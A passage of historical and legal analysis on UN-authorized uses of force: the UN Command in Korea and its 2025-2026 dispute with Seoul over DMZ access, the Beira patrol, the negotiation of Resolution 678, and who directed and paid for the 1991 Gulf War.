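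### The command after the war

The armistice was to last until "a final peaceful settlement", which the parties never reached. American troops stayed under a defence treaty with South Korea, not under a UN resolution. Most of the other contingents left. By May 1971 six other countries still had soldiers in Korea, 201 in total, of whom 168 were Thai.

Those figures come from *Legal Aspects of the UN Presence in Korea* (Starr and Johnson, 1972), the State Department study of how the command might end. Starr and Johnson found the procedure for ending it rather simple. The Council could repeal Resolution 84 or just its paragraph on the unified command, or the United States could end the command by itself by reporting to the Council that it would no longer serve in that role.

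They worried more about what would happen without the command. Its commander had signed the armistice for one side, so it would be unclear who on that side had to observe it. China and North Korea would care most about the South Korean army, which the command formally controlled, though Starr and Johnson called this control "little more than a legal formality". It would also be unclear who could appoint the southern side's five members of the Military Armistice Commission, the joint body of ten officers that supervised the truce.

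American bases in Japan gave Washington another reason to keep the command. In 1960 the United States had promised to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from Japanese soil, but a secret minute made an exception for an immediate response, under the UN Command, to an attack on UN forces in Korea. Ending the command would have ended that exception. Starr and Johnson advised against seeking to end the command until there was an overall settlement of the Korean question. The risk to the armistice concerned everyone in Korea, but the base rights mainly benefited the United States, and the Council had not considered them when it adopted Resolution 84.

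By 1975 many newly independent states had joined the Assembly, and the United States could no longer count on a majority there. On 18 November that year, the Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. Resolution 3390 A, which the United States and its allies supported, passed by 59 votes to 51 with 29 abstentions. It urged talks on dissolving the command and, at the same time, making new arrangements to keep the armistice in force. Resolution 3390 B, which North Korea's supporters sponsored, passed by 54 to 43 with 42 abstentions. It called for dissolving the command, withdrawing all foreign troops under the UN flag and replacing the armistice with a peace agreement.

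Both texts envisaged ending the command, but they differed on what had to accompany this, and neither was binding. The United States had already offered in June to dissolve the command on 1 January 1976 if China and North Korea agreed that the armistice would continue, with American and South Korean officers succeeding the commander. China and North Korea did not accept, and the command remained.

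In 1978 the United States and South Korea set up a Combined Forces Command and moved the South Korean forces into it (Teo 2026, *DMZ dispute exposes deeper fault lines in US-South Korea alliance*). The UN Command lost most of its troops as a result but remained responsible for the armistice. South Korea regained peacetime control of its forces in 1994, but an American general would still command them in war.

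North Korea continued to ask the UN to dissolve the command. In a letter to its foreign minister dated 24 June 1994, Boutros-Ghali replied that the Council had only recommended the command's creation, specifying that it be under the authority of the United States, and had not established it as a subsidiary body under the Council's control. He concluded that the decision to dissolve it belonged to the American government and not to any UN organ.

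This goes further than the American lawyers did in 1972, since they thought the Council could also end the arrangement. Their view seems sounder on that point, because a body that makes a recommendation can normally withdraw it. The difference has little practical effect, as the United States could veto a repeal.

### The dispute with Seoul, 2025 and 2026

The UN Command now has eighteen member states. Germany, the newest, joined in 2024 without a Security Council decision. *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps* (Yi, 2026) describes the command as working under the direction of the United States Joint Chiefs of Staff, not the UN. Its commander, the American general Xavier Brunson, also leads the 28,500 American troops in South Korea and the Combined Forces Command.

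The UN Command's main remaining power is over the demilitarized zone, a buffer extending two kilometres on either side of the line dividing the two Koreas. On 29 August 2025, South Korean lawmakers proposed a bill to promote the zone's peaceful use, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The bill would let the South Korean government approve non-military visits to the southern half, which have needed the command's permission since 1953.

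In setting out its legal case that December, the command cited paragraph 10 of the armistice, which makes its commander responsible for civil administration south of the line (Croizer, 2025, *UNC Statement on UNCMAC authorities and procedures*). Paragraph 9 bars anyone, "military or civilian", from entering without authorization from the Military Armistice Commission, except people engaged in civil administration and relief. In January 2026 the command called the bills "completely at odds" with the armistice. One of its officials argued that by passing the law, South Korea would in effect declare that it no longer wished to be subject to the agreement, according to Asia Business Daily's *UNC*.

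South Korea's unification ministry replied that the bills did not conflict with the armistice because they required the government to consult the command first, according to Yonhap's *Unification ministry says DMZ access bills do not conflict with armistice* (2026). But consulting the command is not the same as needing its approval, and paragraph 9's reference to civilians is hard to reconcile with a separate South Korean power over peaceful visits. Seoul can point to the preamble, which describes the armistice's terms as "purely military in character", but the command has the better argument on the text alone.

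The UN Command's political case is weaker. The armistice gave control of access to the Demilitarized Zone to a commission with equal numbers from both sides. North Korea and China no longer take part, so the UN Command has in effect taken over the commission's functions, according to Asia News Network's *Authority over DMZ access tests Seoul-United Nations Command coordination*. An American general therefore exercises powers that the armistice gave to a joint body, over land that South Korea regards as its own. Croizer acknowledges that South Korean troops do most of the policing, rescue and safety work there.

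The command has also contradicted Seoul about the North's conduct. In June 2026 the South Korean defence ministry called new North Korean fences near the dividing line a clear violation of the armistice. *UNC, S. Korean gov't clash over NK's border activity* (Bahk, 2026) reported that the command publicly disagreed. It considered fences lawful if they stayed north of the line and brought in no heavy weapons, and pointed out that South Korea had more than 36 construction and clearing projects in the southern half of the Demilitarized Zone. American leadership of the command does not always favour South Korea, and here it may have helped to calm a dispute.

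Tensions rose again after a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers on 21 September. The command and South Korea investigated jointly and found that the North had broken the armistice. On 14 October Brunson told a conference in Washington that, from the command's perspective, South Korea "begins at the southern boundary fence". A South Korean village lies beyond that fence, inside the Demilitarized Zone. Seoul complained to Washington, and the command answered that its duties were military and administrative and did not affect South Korea's sovereignty (Bahk 2026, *S. Korea conveys concerns to US over USFK commander's DMZ remarks*).

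At the same conference, Brunson said that conditions had changed for the transfer of wartime command over South Korean forces, which Seoul wants to complete by 2028. That command belongs to the Combined Forces Command, not the UN Command. But Brunson leads both, so South Koreans had reason to see the two disputes as parts of one question about how much authority an American general should hold in their country.

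President Lee Jae Myung proposed in August that the two Koreas, the United States and China hold talks to replace the armistice with a peace settlement. This revived the argument over disbanding the command. South Korean progressives argue that it takes no orders or money from the UN, while conservatives call it a subsidiary body that the Council lawfully created (Financial News, *After Four-Party Talks, Calls Grow for Disbanding UNC and Transferring DMZ Jurisdiction*, 2026). Boutros-Ghali's letter contradicts the conservatives' description. Conservatives also value the command because they think member states could send troops in a new war without another Council resolution. Those states would then be relying on a 1950 recommendation that has no end date.

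On 19 November, Lee still hoped for talks with the North that would lead to discussions on ending the war, according to Reuters' *South Korea’s Lee says hopes reopening talks with North Korea could lead* (2026). At a security forum in Seoul on 2 December, Brunson defended the command as a living legal body, not a relic of the Cold War, according to 오's *첫 서울시 안보포럼 참석 브런슨* (2026).

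## How Resolution 678 was negotiated, August to November 1990

Between the Korean War and the Gulf crisis, the Council authorized a state to use force on its behalf only once, in 1966, when it let Britain stop oil tankers off the coast of Mozambique.

### The Beira patrol, 1966 to 1975

In November 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence to avoid majority rule. The Council asked all states to stop supplying Rhodesia with oil. Britain ruled out an invasion, and Prime Minister Harold Wilson said in January 1966 that sanctions might end the rebellion within weeks. By February oil was arriving by road from South Africa, and a Rhodesian minister announced that a tanker would soon reach Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique with a pipeline to Rhodesia.

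Britain set up a naval patrol off Beira on 1 March 1966, more than five weeks before it had a Council resolution. Mobley (2002), in *The Beira Patrol*, reconstructs the decision from declassified British documents. At first the navy could stop and board a tanker only with the consent of its flag state, and aircraft typically spotted a tanker only fifteen hours before it could reach the port. Wilson had hoped to avoid a Chapter VII resolution. He told New Zealand's prime minister that if African pressure made one unavoidable, Britain should steer it towards an embargo on oil alone. British diplomats were to keep South Africa out of the discussion, because London still hoped to persuade South Africa to change its policy. Many African and Asian governments wanted military measures against Rhodesia itself.

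Britain largely got the text it wanted. The Council adopted *Resolution 221 (1966)* on 9 April by ten votes to none, with France, the Soviet Union and three other members abstaining. The Council found a threat to the peace and called on Britain to prevent ships from bringing oil for Rhodesia to Beira, "by the use of force if necessary". It also empowered Britain to seize the tanker *Joanna V* if it unloaded its oil there. The Council did not ask for reports or set an end date.

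The patrol did little to stop the oil. A British navy minister told Parliament in October 1971 that it had stopped about 50 tankers (Hansard, 1971). The member who had asked the question replied that the patrol had mainly diverted the trade to Lourenço Marques, a Mozambican port the resolution did not cover. The navy wanted to end the patrol, but the government feared that withdrawal would look like giving up on sanctions, and kept ships there until Mozambique became independent in 1975. Mobley calls Britain "a prisoner of its own Security Council resolution". The missing end date in Resolution 84 had suited the United States, but Britain, the authorized state at Beira, found its mandate hard to leave.

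### From condemnation to blockade

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council adopted Resolution 660 the same day by fourteen votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. The resolution condemned the invasion, demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally, and called on the two countries to negotiate. Abdallah al-Ashtal, Yemen's ambassador to the UN, told Paul (1991) in *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution* that he had never before seen the Council take a decisive step within the first 24 hours of a crisis.

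Resolution 661 followed on 6 August, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It banned nearly all trade and financial dealings with Iraq and occupied Kuwait, apart from medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. The Council set up a committee to monitor the sanctions. In the preamble, it affirmed the right of individual or collective self-defence against Iraq's attack. The United States and Britain could therefore argue that they had a legal basis to fight for Kuwait without another vote. Other governments replied that the sanctions were the kind of Council measures that end this right under Article 51.

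The United States began sending troops and aircraft to Saudi Arabia that same week, at the Saudi government's invitation. In mid-August American warships started intercepting Iraqi shipping at Kuwait's request, so forces were in place before the Council acted, as in Korea and at Beira. Several Council members thought only the Council could decide to enforce its sanctions with warships. The United States agreed to seek a resolution, and the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 665 (1990)* on 25 August by thirteen votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen again abstaining.

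Resolution 665 called on states "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" that had ships in the area to halt and inspect all shipping entering or leaving the area. They could take whatever measures were necessary under the Council's authority, provided these suited the circumstances. The sponsors had dropped a reference to minimum force from an earlier draft. China's delegate then said his government did not read the resolution as permitting force, but the navies assumed it did.

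In paragraph 4 the Council asked the states concerned to coordinate their actions "using as appropriate mechanisms of the Military Staff Committee". The Committee had done almost nothing since 1948, so even a passing reference was remarkable. But the words "as appropriate" let the states with the ships decide whether to use it, and coordination is much less than the "strategic direction" Article 47 of the Charter provides for. Al-Ashtal complained in December that those states were enforcing the sanctions "as they wish" while claiming the Council's legitimacy.

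### The Soviet interest in a UN command

When the United States called for a multinational force in August, the Soviet Union replied that it would join only a UN force, according to Dallal's *International Law and the United Nations' Role in the Gulf Crisis*. Before voting for the blockade, Soviet diplomats also tried to put the American, Soviet and other forces in the Gulf under the UN flag. *Bush To Gorbachev*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected that this would have given Moscow some control over American forces through its veto in the Council. The Joint Chiefs had used much the same argument against Trygve Lie's committee in 1950, though they had worried then about any UN supervision, not Soviet supervision in particular.

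In September, Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze suggested to the General Assembly a rapid response force with units from several countries, including all five permanent members, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Soviet officials had raised the idea during the previous two years as part of a plan to revive the Military Staff Committee. A few days later, Shevardnadze said that Soviet troops would take part in an offensive if the UN ordered one. According to the Los Angeles Times, this was the first unequivocal Soviet promise to do so. Earlier in September, Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev had opposed using force even if sanctions failed.

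The Committee met on 29 October, and the permanent members sent higher-ranking officers than ever before, according to a New York Times account reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The military's hand in the United Nations*. The United States sent a three-star general from Washington for the first time, and the first deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff came from Moscow. The officers reviewed the situation in the Gulf and the enforcement of the embargo. According to a catalogue summary of a telegram from the British mission, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Gulf War* files, the Americans had agreed to a meeting of the Committee, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher opposed it because it had "no agenda or purpose".

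The United States was willing to let the Military Staff Committee meet, but not to let it direct the troops. China also wanted the Council to act under Article 42 with forces under UN command, according to al-Ashtal, and the Soviet Union at first wanted the same. The American refusal was reasonable on military grounds, because the Committee works by agreement among the five permanent members and the Soviet Union could have blocked a plan for a campaign in which American soldiers would do most of the fighting. But Washington could have accepted some conditions without giving up command. The Council could have set an end date for the operation, fixed the intervals between reports or kept the right to approve an advance beyond Kuwait. The resolution it adopted in November included none of these conditions.

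### Agreeing on the words

On 8 November President George H. W. Bush announced reinforcements that would nearly double the roughly 230,000 American troops in the region. Early that month his secretary of state, James Baker, was in Moscow to seek Gorbachev's support. According to a transcript published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, Baker proposed a resolution that "in a general way would sanction the use of all means necessary". He presented it as a way to settle the crisis, because a united Council and a larger army would leave Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, in no doubt that he faced military action.

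Baker wrote in his memoirs that Shevardnadze did not want the word "force" in the text, partly because of the Soviet experience in Afghanistan. The two settled on "all necessary means", and Baker would state in the Council that this included force. Gorbachev wanted Iraq to have one more chance to leave, which became the resolution's "pause of goodwill". The Americans had preferred a deadline of 1 January and the Soviets a later one, and they agreed on 15 January. The delay had little effect on American plans because reinforcements would need about that long to arrive.

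The United States also had reason to move quickly because it held the Council's rotating presidency in November and Yemen would take over on 1 December. A Yemeni president could have delayed the draft but not vetoed it. According to al-Ashtal, Baker approached the foreign ministers of all fourteen other members before the vote.

### Resolution 678, clause by clause

The Council adopted Resolution 678 (1990) on 29 November, "acting under Chapter VII" but without naming an article, and lawyers still argue about the omission. In paragraph 1, the Council demanded that Iraq comply with Resolution 660 and the later resolutions on Kuwait, and allowed it "one final opportunity" to do so.

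Paragraph 2 of Resolution 678 authorizes "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" to act. The Council did not name the states, appoint a commander or offer the use of the UN flag. Any UN member could qualify by working with Kuwait's government, which was in exile in Saudi Arabia and depended on the coalition to regain its country, so it was unlikely to refuse help. The Council left the participating states to arrange command among themselves, whereas in 1950 it had recommended a single command and said which country should lead it.

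Resolution 678 authorized member states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means". Both a sponsor and a critic of the resolution understood this to include force. Baker told the members that if Iraq did not change course, measures "including the use of force" should be authorized. Qian Qichen, China's foreign minister, explained his abstention by saying that the wording "in essence permits the use of military actions". Dallal points out that the phrase does not mention force and argues that the Council had been explicit when it wanted force in the past, but these statements count against that reading. The more serious difficulty is that the resolution lets the states doing the fighting decide what is necessary. Resolution 665 had at least required measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances".

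The authorization has two aims. The first is to uphold Resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", which among other things required Iraq to leave Kuwait and release the foreigners it was holding, and observers could check whether it had done so. The second is "to restore international peace and security in the area", which repeats language from Resolution 83 that had been vague enough to cover an invasion of North Korea. In 1990 one government could have read this aim as satisfied once Kuwait was free, and another as requiring Iraq's disarmament or even the removal of its government.

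Resolution 678 set 15 January 1991 as the date when force could begin, but set no end date for the permission to use it. As with Resolution 84, the United States, Britain or France could therefore veto any later attempt to end the permission.

In paragraph 3 of Resolution 678, the Council requested "appropriate support" from all states, so no state had to send troops or money. In paragraph 4, it requested that the participating states keep it "regularly informed" of progress, but it did not set an interval, list what the reports should contain or assign any body to examine them. It had asked for more supervision of the blockade than of the war, requesting that states report to both the Council and its sanctions committee after consulting the Secretary-General.

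| Resolution | Who may act | What they may do | Reports | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (1950), with 83 | Members giving forces to a command under the United States | Repel the attack on South Korea and restore peace and security in the area | "As appropriate" | None |
| 221 (1966) | The United Kingdom | Stop ships taking oil for Rhodesia to Beira, by force if necessary | None requested | None |
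| 665 (1990) | States working with Kuwait that have ships in the area | Halt and inspect shipping, with measures that fit the circumstances | To the Council and its sanctions committee | None |
| 678 (1990) | States working with Kuwait | Use "all necessary means" if Iraq has not complied by 15 January 1991 | "Regularly" | None |

Erskine Childers, a former UN official writing for MERIP, a research organization on the Middle East, objected that the Council had not carefully determined that sanctions would fail, as he thought Article 42 required. Al-Ashtal similarly said that the embargo was costing Iraq $100 million a day and would work in time. But the Council need not try sanctions first, and in the preamble to Resolution 678 it noted Iraq's refusal to comply "despite all efforts", which arguably implies that it had judged sanctions would not work. Still, the embargo had run for less than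 four months, and the Council never explained why more time would not help.

### The vote and the reasons members gave

Twelve members voted for Resolution 678, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. Most members sent their foreign ministers, and Baker presided.

Al-Ashtal told the Council that the text was too broad and vague, and that states with forces in the Gulf would decide for themselves what restoring peace in the region required. He called it "a classic example of authority without accountability". In his interview a month later he mentioned a joke that the resolution rested on "Article 41-and-a-half", since Article 41 deals with sanctions and Article 42 with force. He was describing a real gap in the text, but Yemen's close ties with Iraq also gave it an interest in the outcome.

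Cuba's foreign minister, Isidoro Malmierca, argued that the Council was letting some states use military force in disregard of the Charter's procedures. Cuba had supported the demand that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait, so it was objecting to how the Council would enforce that demand.

Qian said the UN should avoid "hasty actions" on such a major question and that China favoured a peaceful solution. China abstained, which the Council does not count as a veto, and the International Court of Justice had accepted this practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. Dallal nevertheless argues that the abstention defeated the resolution.

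Malaysia voted in favour, but with strong reservations. Its foreign minister, Abu Hassan Omar, said that states acting with the Council's authority should be fully accountable to it, and that the resolution did not adequately provide for this. He added that the resolution was not a blank cheque for excessive force. The missing controls were plain to the members at the time, including at least one that supported the resolution.

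### Inducements and penalties

The best-documented bargain concerned a draft resolution on Israel's treatment of Palestinians. Colombia, Cuba, Malaysia and Yemen had the draft before the Council and threatened to press for a vote on it before the one on Iraq. The Washington Institute's *Negotiating in "Good Faith"* (1990) reports that the Bush administration promised to negotiate on the draft in good faith if the four countries let it wait. On 20 December the Council adopted a modified version, Resolution 681, and the United States voted for it. Writing the next day, the institute called this vote the administration's first "payoff" for the passage of Resolution 678. The promise did more to delay the vote on the Palestinian draft than to win support for Resolution 678, which Cuba and Yemen opposed anyway.

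Claims about money are harder to confirm. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2010), Colombia, Ethiopia and Zaire took "kickbacks" and voted yes, and China received diplomatic rehabilitation and renewed development aid after threatening a veto. Western governments had cut aid and diplomatic contacts after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Al-Ashtal also mentions that Ethiopia's poor relations with the United States suddenly improved. The timing gives the claim about China some support, since Bush received Qian at the White House the day after the vote. None of this proves that a government would have voted differently without a reward. Ethiopia, for example, had its own reasons to defend the borders of small states.

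Yemen was punished more openly. James Paul asked al-Ashtal about an American official's remark, reported in the New York Times, that Yemen's would be "the most expensive vote you'll ever take". Al-Ashtal did not dispute it. The United States then cut its aid, which most accounts put at $70 million. The State Department's later background notes on Yemen link a drastic reduction to Yemen's conduct in the Council and list $2.9 million in remaining development aid for the 1991 fiscal year. Saudi Arabia did far more damage by stopping its economic assistance and sending home about 900,000 Yemeni workers. Those expulsions began in September, so they punished Yemen for its neutrality in the crisis rather than for its November vote.

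The resolution received twelve votes, three more than it needed, so it would still have passed if Colombia, Ethiopia and Zaire had all abstained. Any rewards to those three therefore made passage more secure and the result more impressive. The Soviet vote and China's abstention mattered more, because either country could have vetoed the resolution.

### Aid to elected members

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, examines whether the United States regularly pays for influence in the Council, which one episode cannot show. It uses aid records from 1946 to 2001 to compare what each country received while it sat on the Council with what it received at other times. On average, a country's American aid rose by 59 percent during its term, and its aid from the UN rose by 8 percent.

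A seat brought a typical developing country an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In years when the Council dealt with major crises, judged by the volume of New York Times coverage, the gains were about $45 million and $8 million. Aid rose around the year of a country's election and fell back almost as soon as it left the Council. A general improvement in relations with Washington would not normally follow a two-year term so closely, and a member cannot stay on by pleasing a donor, because the Charter bars immediate re-election. The study is quite convincing evidence that seats attract money, but not that the money changes votes. The United States might also be paying for advance notice, help with drafting or general goodwill.

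Later studies found similar effects at lending institutions where the United States has great influence. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland reported in 2009 that elected Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. In a 2015 study of up to 314 International Monetary Fund programmes in 101 countries, they found that Council members' loans carried about 30 percent fewer conditions. A government can therefore gain from its seat even when its bilateral aid does not change.

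The population may not share the benefit. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith (2010) compared elected members with similar countries that were not elected. Four years after the start of a term, the members' economies were about 3.5 percent smaller by comparison, with the worst results in non-democracies. This fits the idea that donors pay leaders for political support and pay little attention to how they spend the money. Other explanations are possible, because countries do not win seats at random.

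### Why a strong state seeks approval

The United States had the troops to fight in Kuwait without the Council, so it must have wanted something other than troops from the vote. In *Coercion Through IOs* (international organizations), published in 2006, the political scientist Alexander Thompson argues that the Council's approval informs two audiences. Foreign leaders worry about a powerful state's aims, and they can infer that those aims are modest when the state accepts the trouble and limits of going through the Council. Foreign publics know little about the details, but they can see that governments with quite different interests have examined the plan and let it pass.

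Thompson notes that states sought the Council's approval even for Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, when they failed to get it. He also counts more than 200 Chapter VII resolutions between 1990 and 2004, compared with seven during the Cold War. The Council became much busier, but most Chapter VII resolutions do not authorize force.

The argument implies that buying votes makes the Council's approval less reassuring to outsiders, because approval reassures them only if the members could have refused. A yes vote from a government that has just received an aid package is therefore weaker evidence than one from a government with nothing to gain. The limits on the strong state also have to be real. Resolution 678 imposed few limits, although the two months of negotiations and the deadline gave other governments some idea of American aims.

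In 2005, Erik Voeten argued instead that governments value Council approval as a sign that the major powers have agreed to limit the operation, whether or not they have judged its merits or followed the law. On this view, approval can reassure other states even if some members sold their votes, as long as the major powers keep to the agreement.

Security Council approval also helps American presidents at home. The public often rallies behind a president in a crisis. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004) studied presidents' approval ratings during international disputes from 1945 to 2001 and found that this rally was as much as nine percentage points larger when the Council supported the United States. Endorsement by regional organizations had no comparable effect. Some of the difference may arise because presidents take their more popular causes to the Council. Survey experiments avoid this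 problem by describing the same war to everyone and varying only who endorses it. In one such experiment, Joseph Grieco and colleagues (2011) found that endorsement by international organizations raised American support for a war, especially among people who distrusted the president but valued those organizations.

### Bargaining with a state that can act alone

Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) uses a formal model to analyze what happens when a powerful state can act without the Council.

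On a line of possible outcomes, let 0 be the situation as it stands and 1 the outcome the strong state most wants. Another permanent member, which can veto any resolution, prefers a mild response at 0.2. Each government's loss is the distance between the actual outcome and the one it prefers. If nobody can act without a resolution, a veto leaves the outcome at 0, which is 0.2 away from what the veto holder wants. The veto holder will therefore accept nothing beyond 0.4, which is equally far away on the other side, so the strong state can get 0.4 at best.

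Now suppose that the strong state can reach 0.8 by acting alone, but would lose the equivalent of 0.1 in allies, money and public support. Adding the remaining distance of 0.2 brings its total loss to 0.3. It will therefore accept a resolution only if the outcome is at least 0.7, which would leave it no worse off than acting alone. A veto would now lead to 0.8 instead of keeping the situation at 0, so the veto holder will accept anything up to 0.8. Both governments therefore prefer an agreed outcome between 0.7 and 0.8 to separate action, though at each end of the range one of them is indifferent.

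The veto holder votes for, or at least does not block, an outcome far beyond the 0.4 it would have accepted before, and may end up three times as far from its preferred point as it was at the start. A large Council majority can therefore hide that some members would have preferred no action at all. If the strong state also writes the draft and can refuse amendments, the result will be close to 0.8, and the veto will gain its holder almost nothing.

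The range depends on how much the strong state values approval, and a state that badly needs the Council's support is easier to restrain. If the penalty for acting alone were 0.5, the strong state would accept any outcome from 0.3 upwards, and a determined veto holder could bargain for much more. If the penalty rose above 0.8, acting alone would be worse for the strong state than doing nothing, so its threat would no longer be believable and the limit would return to 0.4.

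The example fits the autumn of 1990 in some respects. American forces were already in Saudi Arabia, Bush and Thatcher could appeal to self-defence, and the Soviet Union had to expect a war whether or not it used its veto. Moscow got a pause, a slightly later deadline and softer wording, but no share in command. One would expect such small concessions if Washington had little to lose by going ahead alone.

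But acting alone might have been politically difficult for Bush. On 12 January 1991 Congress authorized him to use force to implement Resolution 678, but the Senate vote was only 52 to 47. Without the Council's approval he might have lost that vote, and some Arab governments would have found it harder to stay in the coalition. If so, the Soviet Union and China could have asked for more control over the operation. But Moscow also wanted economic help from Washington, and China wanted an end to its isolation after Tiananmen. The model's single line leaves out these aims, which may explain why the two governments did not press harder, and why the United States won the approval it needed mainly through diplomacy and aid while giving up so little control over the war.

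## Who directed the Gulf War, January to April 1991

The Council had let the states helping Kuwait decide among themselves who would command the war. They set up two chains of command, one American and one Saudi, neither of which reported to the Council. The first aircraft and cruise missiles set off for Iraq early on 17 January 1991, within a day of the deadline in Resolution 678. The coalition bombed targets in Iraq and in occupied Kuwait for more than five weeks, then launched a ground offensive on 24 February and stopped it 100 hours later.

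Counts of the coalition's members vary. Walker (1991), in *The Crisis over Kuwait, August 1990*, gives 28, while a speaker at the International Peace Institute (2011) gave more than 30. The total depends largely on whether one includes states that sent only a ship or a medical team. Walker's list of contributors includes the Soviet Union, whose forces took no part in the fighting.

### Two commanders

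General Norman Schwarzkopf led the American forces as head of Central Command, the United States headquarters for the Middle East. Lieutenant General Prince Khalid bin Sultan led the Saudi forces and the other Arab contingents. Britain placed its troops under Schwarzkopf but kept decisions on grand strategy and policy, and France later did the same. The Arab contingents followed Schwarzkopf's lead but did not formally give him authority over their troops. Some people wanted a political committee and a council of military commanders to coordinate the coalition, but the governments created neither.

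By the end of February the United States had about 540,000 troops in the region. Britain had sent about 45,000, Egypt about 35,000, and France and Syria roughly 15,000 each. Saudi Arabia supplied most of the rest.

Saudi Arabia had more influence than these numbers suggest, because the coalition could hardly have fought without its territory. The defence agreements that the United States negotiated with Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states in August 1990 were still unpublished when Walker wrote. In November the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed that an offensive from Saudi soil would need the approval of both President Bush and King Fahd. The king could therefore block such an offensive, whereas the Council had set only the earliest date on which it could begin.

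The two commanders, Schwarzkopf and Khalid, later argued about who had decided what. At the end of January Iraqi troops occupied Khafji, a Saudi border town whose garrison had already left, and Saudi and Qatari troops retook it with American air and artillery support. Schwarzkopf wrote in his memoirs that he had persuaded a reluctant Khalid to pull the garrison out. Khalid disputed this in the Los Angeles Times (1992). He accepted that Kuwait would not have been freed without the United States, but said that the war would have been far harder, if not impossible, to fight without Saudi ports, airfields, money and fuel.

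Other governments restricted what their own forces could do. Egyptian and Syrian troops fought in Kuwait but did not join the advance into Iraq. France at first let its aircraft attack only targets in Kuwait, and its defence minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, resigned on 29 January because he thought the war was moving beyond the aims the UN had set. These restrictions did not limit the campaign as a whole, because American forces could carry out the operations that other governments refused.

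### Who chose the targets

American officers in Washington drafted the first plan for the air war in August 1990. A small group in Riyadh under Brigadier General Buster Glosson then expanded it. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, Schwarzkopf's air commander, turned it into a daily order that gave each air force its targets and times. British and Saudi officers joined the planning after Americans had done much of the work. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the target list.

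According to Walker, the coalition first attacked command centres, weapons plants, air defences, airfields and missile launchers, then increasingly troops and supply routes. It also bombed power stations, oil refineries and bridges. After Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Israel, the United States diverted many aircraft to hunt for the launchers, largely to keep Israel from retaliating and driving Arab states out of the coalition. This may have been good strategy, but the United States decided on it without the Council, which had not discussed the defence of Israel.

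### Who paid

The UN paid for none of the fighting. The Pentagon estimated the war's extra cost to the United States at about $61 billion, and other governments covered about $54 billion of that in cash or in kind. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait gave more than $16 billion each, Japan $10 billion, Germany over $6 billion and the United Arab Emirates about $4 billion. None of these five had a seat on the Council in 1991. The cash went into an American government account, and Congress decided how to spend it.

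The United States also gave coalition members financial help, including cancelling about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. MERIP's *The Use and Abuse of the UN in the Gulf Crisis* (1991) argues that Washington used "massive economic inducements" to bring other states into the region before Arab governments had enough opportunity to settle the crisis themselves. But Egypt had its own reasons to oppose Iraq, its rival for leadership of the Arab world, so the debt relief does not show that Washington bought its participation.

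### What the coalition told the Council

The Council had asked the participating states to keep it "regularly informed", and they reported often enough to meet that request. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council* (1993) lists letters from the United States, Britain, France and Kuwait on 17 January, the first day of the war. Canada and Italy wrote within the following week. Saudi Arabia sent reports on its operations in specific weeks, such as 3 to 9 February.

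The letters often contained little information. On 25 January the United States sent the Council the text of a briefing that Cheney and Powell had given to journalists two days earlier. A British letter of 21 January was one page long, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 January 1991 from the Permanent Representative* (1991). The coalition broke no rule by writing so little, because the Council had not said what the reports should contain.

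Much fuller accounts were written for American readers. The US Department of Defense wrote *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) because Congress required it by law. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, commissioned in August 1991, examined the planning, conduct and effects of the bombing for the United States Air Force. The American government thus had to explain the war to Congress in detail after it ended, but only had to keep the Council regularly informed while it lasted.

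Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar openly acknowledged that he had little control over the war. Early in the fighting he said the UN could do little about the crisis for now, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War*. In February he told European newspapers that the Council had authorized the war but that it was not a UN war, because the UN did not control the operations and its flag did not fly over them. One of the papers ran the interview under the headline that the UN had "no role in running the war".

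He could still criticize the fighting in public. When allied aircraft bombed the road from Baghdad to Amman, which refugees were using to reach Jordan, he condemned the raids and called Jordan an innocent victim. The State Department answered that Jordanian drivers were using the road to break the embargo and that Iraq was mixing military equipment with civilian convoys, the Los Angeles Times reported. Iraq held him personally responsible for the bombing of its cities, although he had no power to cancel a raid. He rejected the charge and again urged Iraq to leave Kuwait.

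### Three weeks without a meeting

On 23 January the five members of the Arab Maghreb Union (Algeria, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia) asked for an urgent Council meeting on the war. Morocco had sent troops to Saudi Arabia. Sudan and Jordan supported the request. Yemen and Cuba, both Council members, asked for meetings on 24 and 28 January.

The Security Council did not formally meet on the war until 13 February, three weeks after the first request, although its rules of procedure require the president to call a meeting when any member asks for one. In the meantime it met on Lebanon and on the situation between Iran and Iraq. A newsletter on UN affairs blamed American resistance for the delay, and The Economist wrote that the Americans had kept the UN "at arm's length" during the fighting. A meeting would have made coalition members answer questions in public while the bombing was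 at its heaviest, but it would not have stopped the war, since the United States, Britain and France could each veto a ceasefire.

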